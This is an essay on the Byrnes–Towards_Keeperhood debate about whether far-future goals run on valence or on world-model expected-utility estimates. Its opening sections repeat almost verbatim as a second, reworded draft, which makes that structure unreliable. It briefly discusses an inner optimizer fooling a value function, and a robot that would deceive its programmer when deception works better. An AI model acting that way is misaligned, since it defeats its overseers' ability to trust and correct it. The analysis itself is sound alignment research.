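# Whether agents pursue far-future goals through a world model's expected-utility estimates or through valence attached to thoughts

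## The parts of a planning mind and the question in dispute

People sometimes work for decades toward an outcome that will come late or not at all, and an advanced AI system might do the same. A common model of such an agent has two learned parts, one that predicts what would follow from a plan and another that scores plans as good or bad. There is less agreement about which part matters more when the goal is far away. In *steve2152's Shortform*, a running page of short posts on the AI Alignment Forum, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2019) treats the learned scores as central. A commenter there, Towards_Keeperhood, instead treats explicit calculation by the predicting part as central, at least in the most capable agents.

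A hypothetical plant breeder is trying to produce chestnut trees that survive blight. Each cross takes years to show whether it resists the fungus, and the forest she has in mind would stand long after her death. We can ask why she keeps going out on cold mornings to measure cankers when she could stay in bed. We can also ask why she chose this plan instead of trying to insert a resistance gene in a laboratory, or leaving chestnuts alone and working on wheat. The answers may have little to do with each other. Perhaps she goes out because her colleagues admire persistence, or because she likes to think of herself as someone who finishes things. Neither reason would explain why she crosses trees instead of editing genes. The dispute depends on keeping these questions separate, because it is easy to mistake a good answer to one for an answer to the other.

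### One small plan

The parts are easier to see in a plan that takes ten minutes. Late in the morning, the breeder thinks, "I'll walk to the bakery and eat a cinnamon roll."

Her *world model* is the learned part of her that predicts what is true and what would follow from a plan. It represents the rain outside, the length of the walk, and the chance that the rolls haven't sold out. When she thinks of going out, it predicts that her shoes will get wet and that she will then probably get a roll. These predictions don't include any judgment that wet shoes are bad or rolls are good.

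When she bites into the roll, the sweetness triggers a *primary reward*, a signal built into her nervous system. She never had to learn to find sugar rewarding. Byrnes thinks other people's approval is also a primary reward, and much of his case depends on this.

At her desk, though, she has no sugar yet. The *value function* gets her out of the chair. It is a learned part that scores thoughts or states, shaped by past rolls and past soakings. A thought here means whatever she has in mind at a moment, including a plan together with its predicted outcome. The score is the thought's *valence*, a single positive or negative quantity that makes the thought motivating or demotivating. If the valence is positive, the thought stays and she reaches for her coat, and if it is negative, another thought replaces it. Valence differs from pleasure, since the thought of filing a tax return before the deadline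 can have enough valence to bring someone to the desk without being at all enjoyable.

Prediction and scoring can change independently. Suppose she remembers that the bakery closes on Mondays. She no longer expects to get a roll, so the plan loses its appeal, though she likes rolls as much as before. Suppose instead that a roll made her sick last week. She can still predict getting the roll as confidently as ever, but the thought of it is now unpleasant. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* traces all of an adult's likes and dislikes to a lifetime of such changes, which ultimately stem from reward calculations centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, old structures deep in the brain.

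### Proposing, predicting and scoring

Computer scientists call this kind of arrangement *actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning*, where reinforcement learning means learning by trial and reward. The "actor" proposes an action, the "model" predicts its result, and the "critic", another name for the value function, scores the prediction. If the score is good, the proposal goes ahead; otherwise, the actor proposes something else, and the process repeats until a proposal scores well. In a brain, the boundaries between these parts are probably blurry. Byrnes groups the actor and the world model together as the "thought generator" and calls the critic the "valence thought assessor".

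Game-playing programs show why such an agent needs a critic as well as rewards. Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its reward function consists only of +1 for giving checkmate, −1 for suffering it and 0 for a draw. This offers no guidance for most of a game, because opening moves bring no reward whether they are good or bad, so the program has to judge positions by a learned estimate of how they will turn out. Byrnes stresses that agents of this type evaluate possible plans with this learned value function, the critic, and not with the reward function, and that the two can disagree.

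### How the scores are learned

The standard account of how a value function comes by its estimates is *temporal-difference learning*, which corrects each estimate toward the reward just received plus the next estimate. In symbols:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the situation the agent was in and s′ is the one it has just moved to. V(s) and V(s′) are the current estimates of future reward from each. The agent receives reward r on the way. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old value on the left. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the agent expected and what it now has reason to expect. If things turn out better than expected,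 V(s) rises.

To illustrate the rule with made-up numbers, suppose the trip to the bakery has two situations, standing on the street corner and standing at the counter, and eating the roll brings a reward of 10. Both estimates start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. On the first trip, the corner's estimate stays at 0 because the walk to the counter brings no reward and the counter's estimate is still 0. Then she eats the roll, and the counter's estimate rises to 5. On the second trip, the corner's estimate rises to 0.5 × (0.9 × 5) = 2.25, and the counter's rises to 7.5. After many trips, the counter's estimate settles at 10 and the corner's at 9. The corner gains value, even though she never eats there, because it reliably leads to the counter.

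If the bakery stops selling rolls, the same rule lowers the estimates, because each disappointing visit produces a negative error. On Byrnes's account, "predicting reward" describes what the value function is supposed to do, much as a comment in source code describes what the code is supposed to do. The agent actually has a set of numbers left by past updates. Those numbers will probably track reward quite well in familiar situations but not in unfamiliar ones, and a plan for the distant future is nearly always unfamiliar.

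### Judging a plan by calculation

Decision theorists describe another way to judge a plan, which is to list what might come of it and weight the worth of each outcome by its probability. This is its *expected utility*:

EU(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × U(outcome)

P(outcome | plan) is the probability of an outcome if the agent carries out the plan, U(outcome) is a number for how good that outcome would be, and Σ means that the products are added up over all possible outcomes. In this dispute, an *expected-utility estimate* is an explicit judgement of that form. An agent that makes one has the thought that a plan is worth a certain amount, or more than another plan.

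The breeder could choose her career this way. Suppose she measures the worth of an outcome in acres of restored forest. She gives conventional breeding a 30 percent chance of restoring one million acres and gene insertion a 10 percent chance of restoring five million, with nothing restored if the chosen method fails. The expected total is 300,000 acres for breeding and 500,000 for gene insertion, so she chooses gene insertion. If she had put its odds at 5 percent, its expected total would have been 250,000 acres and she would have chosen breeding. Her work for the next thirty years therefore depends on a belief about biology, which is part of her world model. The calculation doesn't require any past experience of restored forests or take into account how she feels about greenhouses.

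The formula doesn't specify where U comes from. It doesn't explain why the breeder counts acres of chestnut as good, or why she would get up from the table and act on the result. The code of the kind of agent Byrnes describes contains a learned value function, whose outputs determine which plans seem good to the agent. It contains no utility function, so he mostly avoids that term for such agents.

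### Why ten years is different from ten minutes

Which method she uses hardly matters for the bakery, but it matters for the forest because of the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.99 for each day of delay. A reward a month away keeps about 74 percent of its value, and a reward a year away about 2.5 percent. Ten years is roughly 3,650 days, and 0.99³⁶⁵⁰ is about 10⁻¹⁶. A forest worth a million cinnamon rolls would then count for about one ten-billionth of a roll in today's decision. Even a slight itch would outweigh that, so discounted reward from the forest cannot by itself guide what she does this morning.

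Keeping half of a reward's value over ten years would require a gentler discount, with a daily factor of about 0.9998. An estimate with that discount has to include nearly everything that will happen to the agent for well over a decade, which makes the effect of one morning's work very hard to detect.

Lack of experience is a separate obstacle, and I think the more serious one.

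## The parts of a planning mind and the question in dispute

People sometimes work for decades toward an outcome that will come late or not at all, and an advanced AI system might do the same. A common model of such an agent has two learned parts, one that predicts what would follow from a plan and another that scores plans as good or bad. There is less agreement about which part matters more when the goal is far away. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2019), in *steve2152's Shortform*, a running page of short posts on the AI Alignment Forum, treats the learned scores as central. A commenter there, Towards_Keeperhood, treats explicit calculation by the predicting part as central, at least in the most capable agents.

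A hypothetical plant breeder is trying to produce chestnut trees that survive blight. Each cross takes years to show whether it resists the fungus, and the forest she has in mind would stand long after her death. One question is why she keeps working, going out on a cold morning to measure cankers when she could stay in bed. Another is why she chose this plan, when she might have tried to insert a resistance gene in a laboratory or worked on wheat instead. The answers may have little to do with each other. Perhaps she goes out in the cold because her colleagues admire persistence, or because she likes to think of herself as someone who finishes things. Neither reason explains why she crosses trees instead of editing genes. The dispute requires keeping these questions separate, because a good answer to one can easily be mistaken for an answer to the other.

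### One small plan

The parts are easier to see in a plan that takes ten minutes. Late in the morning the breeder thinks, "I'll walk to the bakery and eat a cinnamon roll."

Her *world model* is the learned part of her that predicts what is true and what would happen if she followed a plan. It represents the rain outside, the length of the walk, and the likelihood that the rolls haven't sold out. When she thinks of going out, it predicts wet shoes and then probably a roll, but nothing in this prediction makes wet shoes bad or rolls good.

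When she bites into the roll, the sweetness triggers a *primary reward*, a signal that is built into her nervous system rather than learned. Byrnes thinks other people's approval is also a primary reward, and much of his case depends on this claim.

At her desk, though, she has no sugar yet. The *value function* gets her out of the chair. It is a learned part that scores thoughts or states, and past rolls and soakings have shaped it. A thought here means whatever she has in mind at a moment, including a plan together with its predicted outcome. The score is the thought's *valence*, a single positive or negative quantity that makes the thought motivating or demotivating. If the valence is positive, the thought stays and she reaches for her coat, but if it is negative, another thought replaces it. Valence differs from pleasure, since the thought of filing a tax return before the deadline can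 have enough valence to bring someone to the desk without being enjoyable.

Prediction and scoring can change independently. If she remembers that the bakery closes on Mondays, she no longer expects the plan to get her a roll, so it stops appealing to her even though she likes rolls as much as before. If a roll made her sick last week, she can still predict getting one just as confidently, but the thought of it is now unpleasant. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, a post about AI that works like the brain, traces all of an adult's likes and dislikes to a lifetime of such changes. These ultimately stem from reward calculations centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, old structures deep in the brain.

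### Proposing, predicting and scoring

Computer scientists call this kind of arrangement *actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning*. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and reward. The "actor" proposes something to do, the "model" predicts what would come of it, and the "critic", or value function, scores the prediction. The actor keeps making proposals until one scores well enough to go ahead. In a brain, the boundaries between these parts are probably blurry. Byrnes groups the actor and the world model together as the "thought generator" and calls the critic the "valence thought assessor".

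Game-playing programs show why such an agent needs a critic as well as rewards. Byrnes gives AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, as an example of the kind of agent he has in mind. Its reward function gives only +1 for a win by checkmate, −1 for a loss by checkmate and 0 for a draw. This offers no guidance for most of a game, since good and bad opening moves alike earn nothing, so the program has to judge positions by a learned estimate of how they will turn out. Byrnes stresses that agents of this type evaluate possible plans with the learned value function, not the reward function, and that the two can differ.

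### How a value function gets its estimates

The standard answer is *temporal-difference learning*, a rule that corrects each estimate toward the reward just received plus the next estimate. In symbols:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The agent has just moved from situation s to situation s′, receiving reward r on the way. V(s) and V(s′) are its current estimates of how much reward lies ahead from each situation. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards more the longer they take to arrive. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old value on the left. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the agent expected and what it now has reason to expect, so the estimate rises when things turn out better than expected.

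To illustrate the rule with made-up numbers, suppose the trip to the bakery has two situations, standing on the street corner and standing at the counter, and eating the roll brings a reward of 10. Both estimates start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. On the first trip, walking from the corner to the counter brings no reward, and the counter's estimate is still 0, so the corner's estimate stays at 0. Then she eats the roll, and the counter's estimate rises to 5. On the second trip, the corner's estimate rises to 0.5 × (0.9 × 5) = 2.25, and the counter's rises to 7.5. After many trips, the counter's estimate settles at 10 and the corner's at 9. The corner's estimate rises even though she never eats there, because the corner reliably leads to the counter.

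The rule also lowers estimates. If the bakery stops selling rolls, each visit without one produces a negative error, and the estimates fall. Byrnes compares the idea that a value function predicts reward to a comment in a program's source code, which explains what the code is for. The agent itself has only the numbers that past updates produced. Those numbers will probably track reward quite well in familiar situations but not in unfamiliar ones, and a plan for the distant future is nearly always unfamiliar.

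### Judging a plan by calculation

Decision theorists describe another way to judge a plan, which is to list what might come of it and weight the worth of each outcome by its probability. The total is the plan's *expected utility*:

EU(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × U(outcome)

P(outcome | plan) is the probability of an outcome if the agent carries out the plan, U(outcome) is a number for how good that outcome would be, and Σ means adding up the products of P and U over all possible outcomes. In this dispute, an *expected-utility estimate* is an explicit judgement of that form. An agent that makes one has the thought that a plan is worth a certain amount, or is worth more than another plan.

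The breeder could choose her career this way. Say she measures the worth of an outcome in acres of restored forest. She gives conventional breeding a 30 percent chance of restoring one million acres and gene insertion a 10 percent chance of restoring five million, with no forest restored if either fails. Breeding comes to 300,000 expected acres and gene insertion to 500,000, so she chooses gene insertion. If she had put its odds at 5 percent, its total would have been 250,000 and she would have chosen breeding. Her work for the next thirty years therefore depends on a belief about biology, which is part of her world model. She can make this choice without any past experience of restored forests and without considering how she feels about greenhouses.

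The formula leaves open where U comes from. It doesn't explain why the breeder counts acres of chestnut as good, or why she would act on the result. Byrnes mostly avoids the term "utility function" for the agents he describes, because their code instead contains a learned value function, whose outputs determine which plans seem good to the agent.

### Why ten years is different from ten minutes

The choice of method hardly matters for the bakery, but it matters for the forest because of the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.99 for each day of delay. A reward a month away keeps about 74 percent of its value, and a reward a year away keeps about 2.5 percent. Ten years is roughly 3,650 days, and 0.99 to the power of 3,650 is about 10⁻¹⁶. A forest worth a million cinnamon rolls would then weigh about as much in today's decision as one ten-billionth of a roll. Any passing itch would outweigh it,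 so discounted reward cannot by itself guide what she does this morning.

A gentler discount, with a daily factor of about 0.9998, would keep half of a reward's value over ten years. But the estimate would then have to include nearly everything that will happen to the agent for well over a decade, and the effect of one morning's work is very hard to find in that total.

Lack of experience is a separate obstacle, and probably the more serious one. In the bakery example, the value of the roll moved back one step per trip. If a ten-year project consists of daily steps, the simple rule would need about 3,650 complete run-throughs before the first day's estimate changed. Engineers can speed this up, for example by updating many steps at once or replaying stored experience. These methods still need at least one experience of the reward, and the breeder has never restored a forest. If she dies before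 the trees mature, even a discount factor of 1 won't help, because the sum of her own future rewards contains no term for the forest.

She does have the thought of the forest this morning, and because the thought occurs now, the score or estimate that goes with it can influence what she does now, however far off the trees are. Both views depend on this, and each has to explain how an outcome she has only imagined can influence her enough, and by roughly the right amount. Byrnes explains it through things in the present that are already tied to reward, such as the good opinion of people she admires. Towards_Keeperhood explains it through a stored estimate of what each subgoal is worth, since a long chain of subgoals won't fit in anyone's mind at once.

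### The exchange of 2025

Byrnes opened his shortform page in October 2019, but the thread there about these two views dates from the spring of 2025. The comment that started the thread was most likely posted on 3 April 2025, because the links listed under *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, a post about a term the comment discusses, include a comment on Byrnes's shortform from that day.

Byrnes was writing about the terminology of AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its designers intend. He had been dividing this problem in two for actor-critic agents. "Outer alignment" means that the reward function gives rewards that agree with what the designers want. "Inner alignment" means that the value the learned value function assigns to a plan agrees with the plan's eventual reward. He had just noticed that his terms for the two failures were nearly synonymous with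 the existing terms "specification gaming" and "goal misgeneralization".

Towards_Keeperhood objected that an agent could pass both tests and still be deadly. An optimizer with its own values might arise inside the thought generator, mostly invisible to the value function, and propose plans that merely looked good to the value function. Towards_Keeperhood focused on the thought generator because the agent's capability comes from there. Byrnes found this scenario exotic. He replied that programmers building a world model will probably make it search over plausible models of the world, and that such a search is unlikely to find a complete planning agent. He is concerned with the more ordinary danger that each part does its normal job and the resulting plan is catastrophic.

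Towards_Keeperhood admitted to not having thought the scenario through concretely and offered a milder idea, which became the main subject of the thread. The idea was that a world model that includes the agent itself might detect inconsistencies in the agent's value estimates, and that the value function might come to follow the world model's judgement of what serves the agent's interests. On this view, understanding a very capable agent requires looking at the source of its main capability, which is perhaps not the value function's own estimates. Byrnes replied that nearly all of this did not match his model.

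The two came closer to agreeing about what keeps a person going in long-range work. Towards_Keeperhood granted that nearly every thought in such work has enough valence for immediate reasons, such as self-image. The remaining question was why someone works on one problem rather than another.

Byrnes holds that people pursue distant outcomes because the thoughts involved in working toward them have positive valence now. The value function has learned this valence from past primary rewards, many of them social. When people choose between plans, the world model predicts what each plan would lead to, and the value function evaluates whether that is good.

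Towards_Keeperhood holds that very capable, reflective agents achieve far-reaching results by choosing plans based on their world model's explicit estimates of how well each plan serves the goal. Valence may keep such an agent working, but the value function is too simple and inconsistent to identify the plans that succeed.

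## The case for valence attached to thoughts

Byrnes agrees that the value function is simple. In his account, it only scores whatever thought is present, while other machinery finds good plans and works out whether they would succeed. He thinks a long run of such scores is enough to produce what people call foresight, including the kind that keeps someone working toward a goal for decades.

### From a thought to an action

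The cycle begins when the thought generator produces a thought. Perception and belief limit the options. Someone at a desk in Boston can imagine scuba diving off Madagascar, but she can't think that she is doing it right now. She might also recall a face, plan supper or consider standing up. The value function then estimates the thought's valence. The brainstem and hypothalamus set the actual valence, either by copying the estimate or by overriding it based on other information, such as pain from a stubbed toe. If the actual valence is positive, the thought stays, and it can move her muscles and lead to related thoughts. If it is negative, the thought is discarded and another replaces it. The actual valence also corrects the value function, making its next estimate for a similar thought more accurate.

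Comparing two plans often takes more than one turn of this cycle. Byrnes thinks each thought is a pattern of activity across most of the cortex, so a person can't hold "I'll go to the gym" and "I'll go to the café" at once. The person thinks one and then the other, and the thought with the better score tends to come back and stay. He suspects this process evolved from something like the way bacteria swim. A bacterium changes direction at random, but less often while conditions are improving, so on average it ends up somewhere better. Careful deliberation uses the same process as a snap judgment, but the person thinks more thoughts about the plan, each with its own score.

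Byrnes gives the example of ordering a cake for next week while feeling sick. The caller knows she will be well by then, but her brainstem registers the nausea and lowers the valence of any thought that leads toward eating, so picking up the phone feels slightly repellent. She may order anyway because the value function's estimate outweighs this effect. Or she may think of herself as a sensible person who looks ahead, a different thought with a different valence. Byrnes's explanation of much longer projects depends heavily on self-reflective thoughts like this one, which include the thinker.

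In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, Byrnes places valence closer to motivation than to pleasure. Since valence determines whether a thought stays or goes, it is nearly a tautology that people do what has positive valence. If someone goes to the dentist despite dreading it, the thought of going must have had positive valence overall, perhaps because it included avoiding a worse toothache next month. Examples of people doing things they hate therefore can't count against the claim.

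Byrnes's claims beyond the near-tautology could be false. He holds that one score serves every kind of thought, whether it concerns sweaters or the thinker's own character, that all the scores ultimately come from primary rewards, and that thoughts can lead to action only through this score. In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, he compares valence to atoms. Bacteria consist of atoms, but someone who understands only atoms still has a lot to learn about bacteria. The comparison fits the dispute with Towards_Keeperhood. If an agent acts on an explicit estimate of expected utility, the thought containing the estimate had positive valence, but this would be true no matter which part of the agent determined the choice.

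### Adding up the parts of a thought

Nobody can learn a separate score for every thought, since most thoughts are new. Byrnes proposes that the value function scores the concepts that make up a thought and, roughly speaking, adds the results:

valence guess = Σ wᵢaᵢ

Here aᵢ is how strongly concept i is active in the thought, on a scale from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is the weight the concept has acquired from past rewards.

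His example is a person who thinks of picking the lock on a cabinet and eating the candy inside. He gives no figures, so these are made up. Suppose eating candy has a weight of +10, standing up while tired −4, and picking the lock −2. She would have to stand up and pick the lock in any case, so those two concepts are fully active. If she confidently expects to be eating candy within minutes, the candy concept might be active at 0.9:

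0.9 × 10 − 4 − 2 = +3

She gets up. If the candy is hours away, the concept might be active at only 0.3:

0.3 × 10 − 4 − 2 = −3

Now she stays where she is, and some other thought comes to mind. The sum is zero at an activation of 0.6. Doubt about the lock would lower the activation, as delay does, and so would thinking about candy only abstractly. The sum has no separate term for time or probability because both already affect how vivid the outcome is in the thought.

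Scoring by concepts lets the plant breeder judge a plan despite her lack of experience. She has never restored a forest, but she has walked in woods, finished difficult jobs and received praise for them, so a plan that includes those concepts gets a score the first time she thinks of it. Byrnes describes the weights as learned rules of thumb. If the moon has positive valence for someone, the more a plan involves the moon, the more it will appeal to them. Such rules can be crude, but he argues that without them the brain could not judge a new plan.

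Valence can also spread between thoughts through imagination alone. When one thought regularly leads straight to another, the valence of the first moves toward that of the second. The breeder can therefore give this year's crosses some of the forest's appeal by regularly thinking of the crosses and then of the forest.

A plain sum seems to fail for many ordinary thoughts. "Toothache" presumably has a negative weight, yet people welcome the thought that a toothache is about to end, and the worse the toothache is, the more they welcome it. Byrnes replies that concepts can be more complex than single words suggest, so "toothache that is about to end" would be its own concept, with a positive weight. He declines to explain how the brain builds such concepts, because he thinks the details would help people build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human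 mind, more than they would help make it safe. In June 2026 he also noted that linearity is a claim about the value function's guess, which can differ from the valence that the brainstem finally sets.

This defence weakens the formula, because if any awkward combination can count as a new concept, a sum over concepts can reproduce almost any pattern of likes and dislikes. The formula by itself then rules out very little. It does still imply that the intelligence lies in the thought generator, since recognizing that a toothache is about to end takes understanding, which a weighted sum can't provide.

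### Facts from the world model, wants from the value function

In the candy example, the world model predicts whether the plan would work. Someone who expects the lock to hold can't make herself expect otherwise by wanting the candy. The value function has a positive weight on eating candy, which counts for more the more strongly the world model's prediction activates that concept, so the value function doesn't need to assess the lock. The world model learns separately, by comparing its predictions with what happens.

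Even abstract judgments can affect behaviour in this way. Temporal-difference learning gradually gives the thought "I will fail at my goals" a negative valence, because failure has often come with disappointment. Meanwhile, the world model gets better at predicting which plans lead to failure. When the breeder considers a cross that she now knows is hopeless, she also thinks of failing, which lowers the plan's score without the value function having to represent anything about genetics.

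Byrnes applied the same division to Towards_Keeperhood's description of choosing a research project. Towards_Keeperhood had asked which of two plans would do more to lower the probability of an AI catastrophe, and argued that the decision didn't depend on the value function. Byrnes replied that the world model supplies the fact that plan A lowers the probability further, while the value function makes a low probability seem good and a high one seem bad. He suggested that a high probability could acquire valence because people the thinker admires treat it as terrible, or because it brings to mind physical pain or the end of friendship and curiosity. A goal without any such connection, such as increasing the share of shirts with an odd number of buttons, wouldn't motivate anyone.

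This answers the claim that the value function plays no part in the decision, but it doesn't show that the value function settles the difficult part. Once both plans aim at the same result, A is ranked above B by prediction, and Towards_Keeperhood was mainly interested in that ranking.

### A common scale for choices

Byrnes says that his picture of the brain is his own and not a consensus among neuroscientists. The philosopher Peter Carruthers independently supports the part about valence in *On Valence* (2023). He reports growing agreement among scientists who study emotion that valence is the common currency of intuitive decisions, in people and in other animals. When people look ahead, they imagine possible actions and their outcomes, and respond to each possibility with some degree of positive or negative feeling. They generally choose the option with the highest overall valence, unless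 it conflicts with a goal they already have.

Carruthers gives valence two further roles that also appear in Byrnes's account. It drives learning, because an outcome better or worse than expected changes the value that the brain stores for outcomes of that kind. It also affects attention, since things with strong valence are more likely to enter consciousness. Beliefs can also alter valence. People who expect a wine to taste good enjoy it more, and leaping from an airplane can be terrifying or exhilarating depending on whether the jumper believes her parachute works.

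Carruthers's and Byrnes's accounts of valence differ in two ways. Carruthers prefers "common scale" to "common currency" because largely separate brain networks handle positive and negative valence. He thinks people can weigh one against the other, but denies that both lie on a single dimension with a midpoint, whereas Byrnes treats valence as a single number that can be positive or negative. Carruthers also identifies valence with the pleasant or unpleasant side of emotions and desires, while Byrnes means something closer to motivation. The agreement Carruthers describes therefore supports a shared measure for comparing unlike options more strongly than it supports Byrnes's version of that measure.

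Most of *On Valence* concerns what the signal means. According to imperativism, valence is a command about an experience, roughly "more of this!" or "less of this!". According to evaluativism, which Carruthers defends, it represents how good or bad something is. If imperativism is true and valence underlies every decision, people always act to get certain experiences for themselves. The breeder would be working for a feeling she gets from chestnuts, and the trees would matter only as a way to produce it.

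Carruthers argues that representations of value are enough to explain how people learn and choose, so the commands are unnecessary. He adds that valence signals appear in different brain areas from those a command to act would likely involve, and that people stare at a gruesome accident, though a command for less of the experience should make them look away. The question remains open, and Martínez and Barlassina (2026) argue in *The informational profile of valence* that the role of pleasant and unpleasant states in the mind fits commands better than evaluations. Byrnes's scoring cycle would work on either theory, since it needs only a signal that keeps some thoughts and removes others.

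### Why daydreams don't take over

If the brain keeps thoughts with high valence and drops the rest, it isn't obvious why anyone does anything except daydream. In an example from Byrnes, someone's idle thought about cake leads to a possible plan for getting a slice, and then to a decision. A reader asked why the person wouldn't instead drift from cake to the thought of lying under a weighted blanket, then to another pleasant thought, and never get anything done.

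Byrnes replies that a thought's score depends on how strongly it activates the concept of its outcome. Idly imagining cake some day activates the concept of eating cake only weakly. A plan to eat the slice on the plate activates it strongly, so the plan scores higher. Whether an idle thought about cake beats an idle thought about the blanket depends on whether the person is hungry or tired. A plan to get under the blanket right now has a good chance of beating both idle thoughts, but a person who acts on it is no longer daydreaming.

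Byrnes thinks even someone already under the blanket won't simply go on enjoying it, because most of the pleasure comes from getting in and soon fades, after which her mind wanders. Few experiences are pleasant enough to hold people's attention for long without deliberate effort.

This is a good explanation of why a workable plan usually beats a fantasy about the same thing, and it rightly leaves room for daydreaming. Carruthers describes someone proofreading an article who reads the word "island" and suddenly starts thinking of tropical fish and banana groves. The word had brought back memories of a Caribbean holiday, and their positive valence was enough to draw her attention away from a dull task.

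The reply contains less explanation of why the proofreader ever goes back to the article, when she could choose many other things that are just as real and immediate, and more fun. The reader had raised this too, asking why people don't switch topics more often. Byrnes admits he has no rigorous model of this stage of planning.

Bad outcomes raise a similar problem. If negative valence removes a thought, someone who imagines a disaster should stop thinking about it and do nothing to prevent it. Byrnes grants that there is a lot of truth in this, and he connects it to people's reluctance to think about how their hopeful plans might fail. But a person can often reframe the thought. Someone repelled by the idea of losing a war can plan around the more attractive idea of defeating the enemy. Some things, like a bad itch, also hold attention whether or not the person wants to think about them.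 This exception could also account for the people who stare at the accident.

### Work that takes years

The candy mechanism alone wouldn't get the breeder out of bed. Suppose a restored forest has a weight of +100, ten times that of candy, but is so remote that the concept is active at only 0.02. It then contributes +2, which doesn't offset the −4 for standing up tired.

Part of Byrnes's answer to Towards_Keeperhood's point about long chains of subgoals is that people have hierarchical concepts, which stand for many steps at once. Someone assembling a bookcase can think "I'm following the instructions" without thinking of step 14, step 15 and the finished shelf. Similarly, the breeder can think "I'm running the breeding programme" while she measures a canker. This lets her hold the plan in mind as a single concept, but that concept still needs a positive weight from somewhere.

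In May 2025 Byrnes proposed a general rule about where such motivation can come from. If someone wants to do something, either that kind of action has regularly come within about a second of a primary reward, and still does, or she is doing it for some further result she consciously has in mind. In the second case, someone who goes upstairs for a sweater keeps the sweater in mind as she climbs. People can't keep a goal in mind like this through years of work, and the breeder spends most of her mornings thinking about callipers and labels. If Byrnes's rule is right, something about the work itself must be rewarding her as she does it.

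Byrnes thinks this something is nearly always social. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, from late 2025, he considers an 18-year-old who plans to be a doctor in fifteen years and signs up for a chemistry class. He argues that no discount factor can explain this, because the student, like the breeder, has never experienced the outcome. The student needs a reason to take the class now, and Byrnes thinks the reason is almost always that people whose opinion matters to the student would approve.

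Byrnes doubts that saving for a car is a present sacrifice for a later benefit, though it looks like an even clearer case of one. Putting the money aside is partly unpleasant, but the saver is also proud of the plan. She tells her friends about her progress, or imagines telling them, and from the first month this outweighs the unpleasantness. Eventually the saving may feel good even when she isn't thinking of her friends. The example shows how approval could motivate saving, but not that approval is necessary. A car three months away is easy to picture, and the saver may simply be imagining herself driving it, which would satisfy Byrnes's rule just as the sweater does.

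Byrnes gets a better test from plans that other people don't admire. *Earning to give* means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the salary. It became known through effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Byrnes says that people outside the movement tend to assume the donor is lying and really wants the money and status, because it doesn't occur to most people that someone might take the job for its consequences. He takes this as a sign that people rarely begin a long plan without approval for its first step. Earning to give has become more common over the past decade, and he thinks this is probably because a community now admires it.

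However, outsiders have a simpler reason for suspicion. A large salary benefits the person who earns it whether or not they donate, so the stated motive is hard to check. A community also spreads arguments and practical advice along with admiration, and any of these could have brought in more donors. Byrnes finds the same attitude in fiction, where villains make clever, unconventional plans and heroes do what everyone around them would applaud. None of this evidence is experimental, and it shows what people expect of one another, which is only indirect evidence about what moves them.

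Byrnes told Towards_Keeperhood that a person can come to see working for good long-term outcomes as admirable. The work is then rewarding in itself, and the person sincerely aims at the outcomes. Narrower projects that serve those outcomes can then become rewarding too. Towards_Keeperhood accepted that this explains why people put in effort, but not how they choose a project.

### Approval Reward

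Byrnes now calls the source of this motivation "Approval Reward". It is a primary reward, and it is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. I feel good if Zoe seems pleased while paying attention to me, and bad if she seems displeased. I get a fainter version of the reward when I only imagine what Zoe would think. Byrnes believes that people think about how they would look to others perhaps 10,000 times a day, though this figure is a guess, and that they feel the result as pride.

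The imagined version matters most for long projects. Nobody sees the breeder measure her trees on a cold morning, so a reward that required an audience would do little to motivate her. In the made-up sum, suppose the self-reflective thought "I'm someone who finishes things" has a weight of +6 and an activation of 0.8. It adds 4.8, which raises the total from −2 to +2.8, so she gets up.

Towards_Keeperhood found it odd that a brain would reward a thought alone. A simpler design would give the reward only when a person impressed somebody, and the value function would learn to predict that reward. Byrnes's later writing suggests why he rejects that design. He imagines a programmer who secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules, and he expects the robot to end up wanting the programmer to notice it following rules, and to be willing to deceive the programmer when deception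 works better. Humans, however, often take pride in keeping rules when nobody is watching. A reward that responds to the content of thoughts could produce this pride, because the brain's own reward function can react to private motives that a person's friends can't see.

Byrnes also uses Approval Reward to explain which desires people regard as their own. Suppose someone likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire walkers and laugh at readers, she will probably say that she wants to walk more and blame her reading on a bad habit. If they admired readers instead, she would say the reverse. Byrnes argues that people strongly associate thoughts about themselves with how they look to others, so the valence of those thoughts depends mostly on what those others admire, though it can have other sources too.

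Carruthers provides some support for the basic reward, since he lists signs of liking or admiration from one's community among the primary reinforcers in humans, alongside food when hungry and drink when thirsty. But he means actual signs of admiration, and Byrnes's account needs imagined ones to work too. Carruthers also notes that progress toward an existing goal produces positive valence and obstacles produce negative valence, so goals themselves can act as learned rewards. If he is right, a morning's measurements could be rewarding because they advance the programme, whatever anyone would think of them. But Byrnes expects a learned value to fade when no primary reward backs it up, as it does for a depressed person who no longer enjoys jazz, so he would still want to know how the goal stays rewarding for thirty years.

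Byrnes attributes Approval Reward to a circuit centred on small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, but he says that, as far as he knows, nobody has identified these cells. In June 2026 he advised readers to skip his earlier post on the wish to be liked and admired because his thinking had changed so much since.

Approval Reward is also hard to test against ordinary behaviour, because almost any sustained effort fits it. When people seem to defy everyone around them, Byrnes suggests that they are seeking the approval of someone else, such as a film character or a historical figure, or that they have come to admire authenticity itself. People who feel little Approval Reward would make a better test. Byrnes thinks many sociopaths are like this, and he says they can be somewhat more inclined than others to act for long-term consequences. So although approval is the usual source of human persistence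 in his account, it isn't the only possible one.

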